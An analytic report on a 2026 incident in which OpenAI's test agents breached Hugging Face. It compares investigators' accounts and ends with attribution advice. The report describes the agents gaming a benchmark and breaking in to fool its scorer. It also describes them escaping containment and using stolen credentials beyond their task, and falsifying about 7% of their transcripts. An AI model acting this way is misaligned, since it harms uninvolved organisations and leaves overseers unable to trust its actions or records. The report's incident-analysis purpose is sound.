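Hugging Face was right that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion. It also noticed that the software seemed to be built on a framework for security research, which was a good clue. It did not know which model was involved, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a downloadable model without restrictions. The main model was actually unreleased, and its developer had switched off the safeguards for the test.

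The disclosure also mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity", which implies that the intruder was trying to mislead investigators. Eleven days later, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) described about 17,600 actions, most of which had achieved nothing, so some of the supposed decoys may have been failed attempts.

Hugging Face had no reason yet to suspect a test when it reported the breach to law enforcement, so reporting it was reasonable. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), also written before there was reason to suspect one, described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack.

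### The credentials that matched

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. The rest of the sequence of events comes mainly from the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August.

On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research network. The agents had got out of the isolated environment meant to contain them. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. While investigating that breach, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

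This is much stronger attribution than working hours or a similar coding style. Two companies, starting from different records, found the same stolen credentials and storage account. OpenAI also had little reason to accept blame for a break-in it had not caused.

OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline and resumed cyber tests two days later.

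Agents had used Hugging Face users' accounts without permission before the July breach. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used a user's access token that somebody had left exposed on the internet. On 26 May, other agents used six such tokens in requests to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that these events were connected with the July breach.

### Four partial views

The main public accounts rest on different records:

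| Party | What it could examine | What it could not see directly |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own servers' records, and agents' logs recovered from an outside server | The agents' instructions and reasoning |
| HiddenLayer | 510 files from two public repositories | Activity that did not pass through them |
| OpenAI | The tests, the agents' transcripts and its own network | Hugging Face's internal records |
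| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Hugging Face's systems, and events outside an agreed period |

HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, investigated the breach without help from either side. Its *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes two repositories on Hugging Face's own site where the agents had stored tools and stolen files. The uploads cover less than nine hours on 11 and 12 July, but they include the period when the agents were gaining wider access. Copies had also gone to VirusTotal, because Hugging Face sends uploaded files there for scanning.

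The fourth account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published on the same day as OpenAI but had not seen its report beforehand.

Hugging Face's and OpenAI's accounts agree about the malicious dataset, the stolen credentials and the spread through several systems. OpenAI adds that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never reached a release. This fits Hugging Face's finding that its published software was clean.

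The two companies' accounts of lost data are harder to compare. Hugging Face says the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets. OpenAI says agents took rows from private datasets and copied private archives, but does not make clear whether all of these came from the same five datasets. The code repositories belonged to Hugging Face, so their loss does not contradict its statement about customer content.

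### One agent or seven hundred

Hugging Face described a single agent that started from scratch in each short-lived environment but rebuilt its tools and continued. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had shared an improvised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The message board probably explains the continuity that Hugging Face saw. When one agent's run ended, another could read its notes, use the credentials it had found and carry on. One agent acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. To Hugging Face, this would look like one persistent intruder using many temporary machines.

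Both numbers are correct, but "700 attackers" would wrongly suggest that the agents were independent. They were running the same test on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI traced the intrusion to only two models. The internal research model carried out most of it, with a smaller contribution from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running in this test with fewer safeguards. Hugging Face was right to treat the traffic as one campaign with a common source, even though it could not count the agents.

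### What the agents were looking for

The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a planted code, much as in the CTF studies described earlier. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw wasn't exploitable, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both described the break-in as an attempt to cheat on this test. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automated scorer worked.

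Their explanation is convincing because the agents already had the answers. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents developed a universal cheat that let them calculate the planted code for any task. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended flaw, so they broke into Hugging Face partly to find a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues' understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented that check.

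Hugging Face first wrote in its timeline that the five datasets contained solutions to the challenges. In a later version, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, it wrote only that their names and files "suggest a connection" with the challenges and solutions. Dubach tracks this change in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* and credits the companies with dating their corrections. The weaker wording is easier to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' account, though some agents may still have been looking for solutions.

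The transcripts show that at least some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, which contradicts Fortune's statement that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Adrien Carreira, one of Hugging Face's investigators, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. His account is compatible with the transcripts, since an intruder can know that it has no permission and still avoid damage.

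### Six days with a developer's logs

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days working at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They read the agents' messages and transcripts, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting. Hugging Face's records could not have shown how many agents took part or what they wrote about their aims.

Repeated access improved the investigators' work. After a two-day first visit, they raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and after a second visit they reported gaps. OpenAI invited them back and supplied a more complete set of transcripts. On the third visit, they also learned that a word in the messages that they had read as a phase of the project was an agent's name. They might never have discovered this mistake if they had been given only a fixed set of files.

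They also found that the records were not fully reliable. Agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and some made it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such falsification, all of it on a small scale. This is more serious than Claude's exaggerated successes in the GTG-1002 case because it affected the record of commands.

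METR's investigation was only partly independent of OpenAI. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to run the analysis. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also limited the published report to 30 verbatim quotations from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the cases the report notes.

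The investigators also acknowledge that they relied heavily on "often-unreliable" AI agents because they had too much material to read themselves. They write that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgements during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but their wording is probably kinder to OpenAI than that of investigators who did not depend on future invitations.

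Their remit excluded some of the most damaging questions, and they did not examine the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings and cites this work in its public account. A paid adviser can find errors, but its involvement gives outsiders less assurance than a report published under the adviser's own name.

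According to The Decoder, METR proposes that AI companies log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. METR has an interest in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for this work, but the Hugging Face case supports the idea. OpenAI's account of the agents' aims was plausible, but outside researchers who were given access produced a more precise one.

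### Tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had also broken into three real organisations during security tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the breaches happened in misconfigured tests dating back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. A malicious package Mythos 5 made for PyPI ran on 15 systems.

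Meta disclosed a misconfigured test on 5 August, and Google disclosed one in September. Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models, helped run some of the tests at these companies.

The delays matter as much as the number of victims. Hugging Face found its intruders within days and announced the breach before OpenAI had connected it with the test. In Anthropic's case, the public disclosure came about three months or more after the earliest misconfigured test. These tests are designed to measure successful break-ins, so a real one may look normal to the people running them. Somebody has to check whether the model attacked the practice target or a real company with a similar name or address. If the victim hasn't noticed the breach, it may learn of it only through that check.

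These incidents are easy to miscount. Dubach reports that OpenAI later described incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face breach. The Decoder also mentions dozens of incidents that METR has documented across the major AI companies, but that figure is not a count of breached companies, since an agent can misbehave without leaving its developer's systems.

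### An authorised test against an unwilling target

OpenAI was entitled to test its own models, and the test began as an exercise with a purpose-built target. It became an attack in the wild when the agents used other people's credentials and entered the servers of Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. The ATLAS label "exercise" would describe how the event started but not what happened to Hugging Face.

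The breach also caused harm. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and agents copied its private code. The harm could have been worse, because the public repositories contained working credentials. HiddenLayer found one for Hugging Face's Amazon cloud that had remained valid for several hours, and a database credential with no expiry date. Any criminal who was watching could have taken these credentials and used them for purposes beyond the agents' narrow aim.

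No human seems to have intended the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. People at OpenAI could still have been negligent, because they chose to switch off safeguards, gave the task to a model trained for persistence and let the tests continue after warnings.

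Schneier asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compares the case with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and led to its author's conviction under the same law. The comparison works well for the harm an experiment can do but is weaker on intent, because Robert Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a test. Schneier also thinks the same breach by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. He is probably right that people would have been slower to believe it was an accident.

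Some caution about OpenAI's account was also justified. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat claims that a product is dangerously powerful as marketing until someone independent corroborates them. Hugging Face's logs and HiddenLayer's files now corroborate the intrusion, and Wijk and colleagues' work supports the claim that agents coordinated it. The SANS article also points out that the techniques were ordinary.

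### What a victim's analyst could look for

An analyst at Hugging Face would have struggled to tell this intrusion from a crime by its methods. The agents encrypted many of their files and collected far more credentials than they needed to find test answers. They also searched cloud backups and tried to open a database. HiddenLayer concluded that nothing in the files distinguished these tools from those of an attacker with much broader aims.

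The addresses were misleading about the source of the attack. The agents worked through a server that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone on the internet, according to a Modal statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. An analyst who traced the traffic to that server would have found another victim. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of OpenAI's server, but that alone did not prove who was responsible, because a criminal could have broken into OpenAI and used its server in the same way.

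The content of the searches was a better clue. One tool that HiddenLayer recovered searched Hugging Face's systems for the name of the benchmark suite and the group behind its grading service. A thief looking for money would have little reason to do this, but a rival developer might want the same material. The search is therefore good evidence of what the intruder wanted but weaker evidence of who sent the intruder. The lack of a ransom demand is even weaker evidence of that, since spies don't usually make one.

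An analyst who finds signs of a test can ask AI developers to search their own logs for the stolen credentials, server names and storage accounts. That comparison settled the Hugging Face case within a day. It works only if the developer keeps good records, answers honestly and is given these details to search for. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July did not list them. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day to ask about its own data. If Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of OpenAI's server by then, including it in a reply could have revealed the connection three days earlier.
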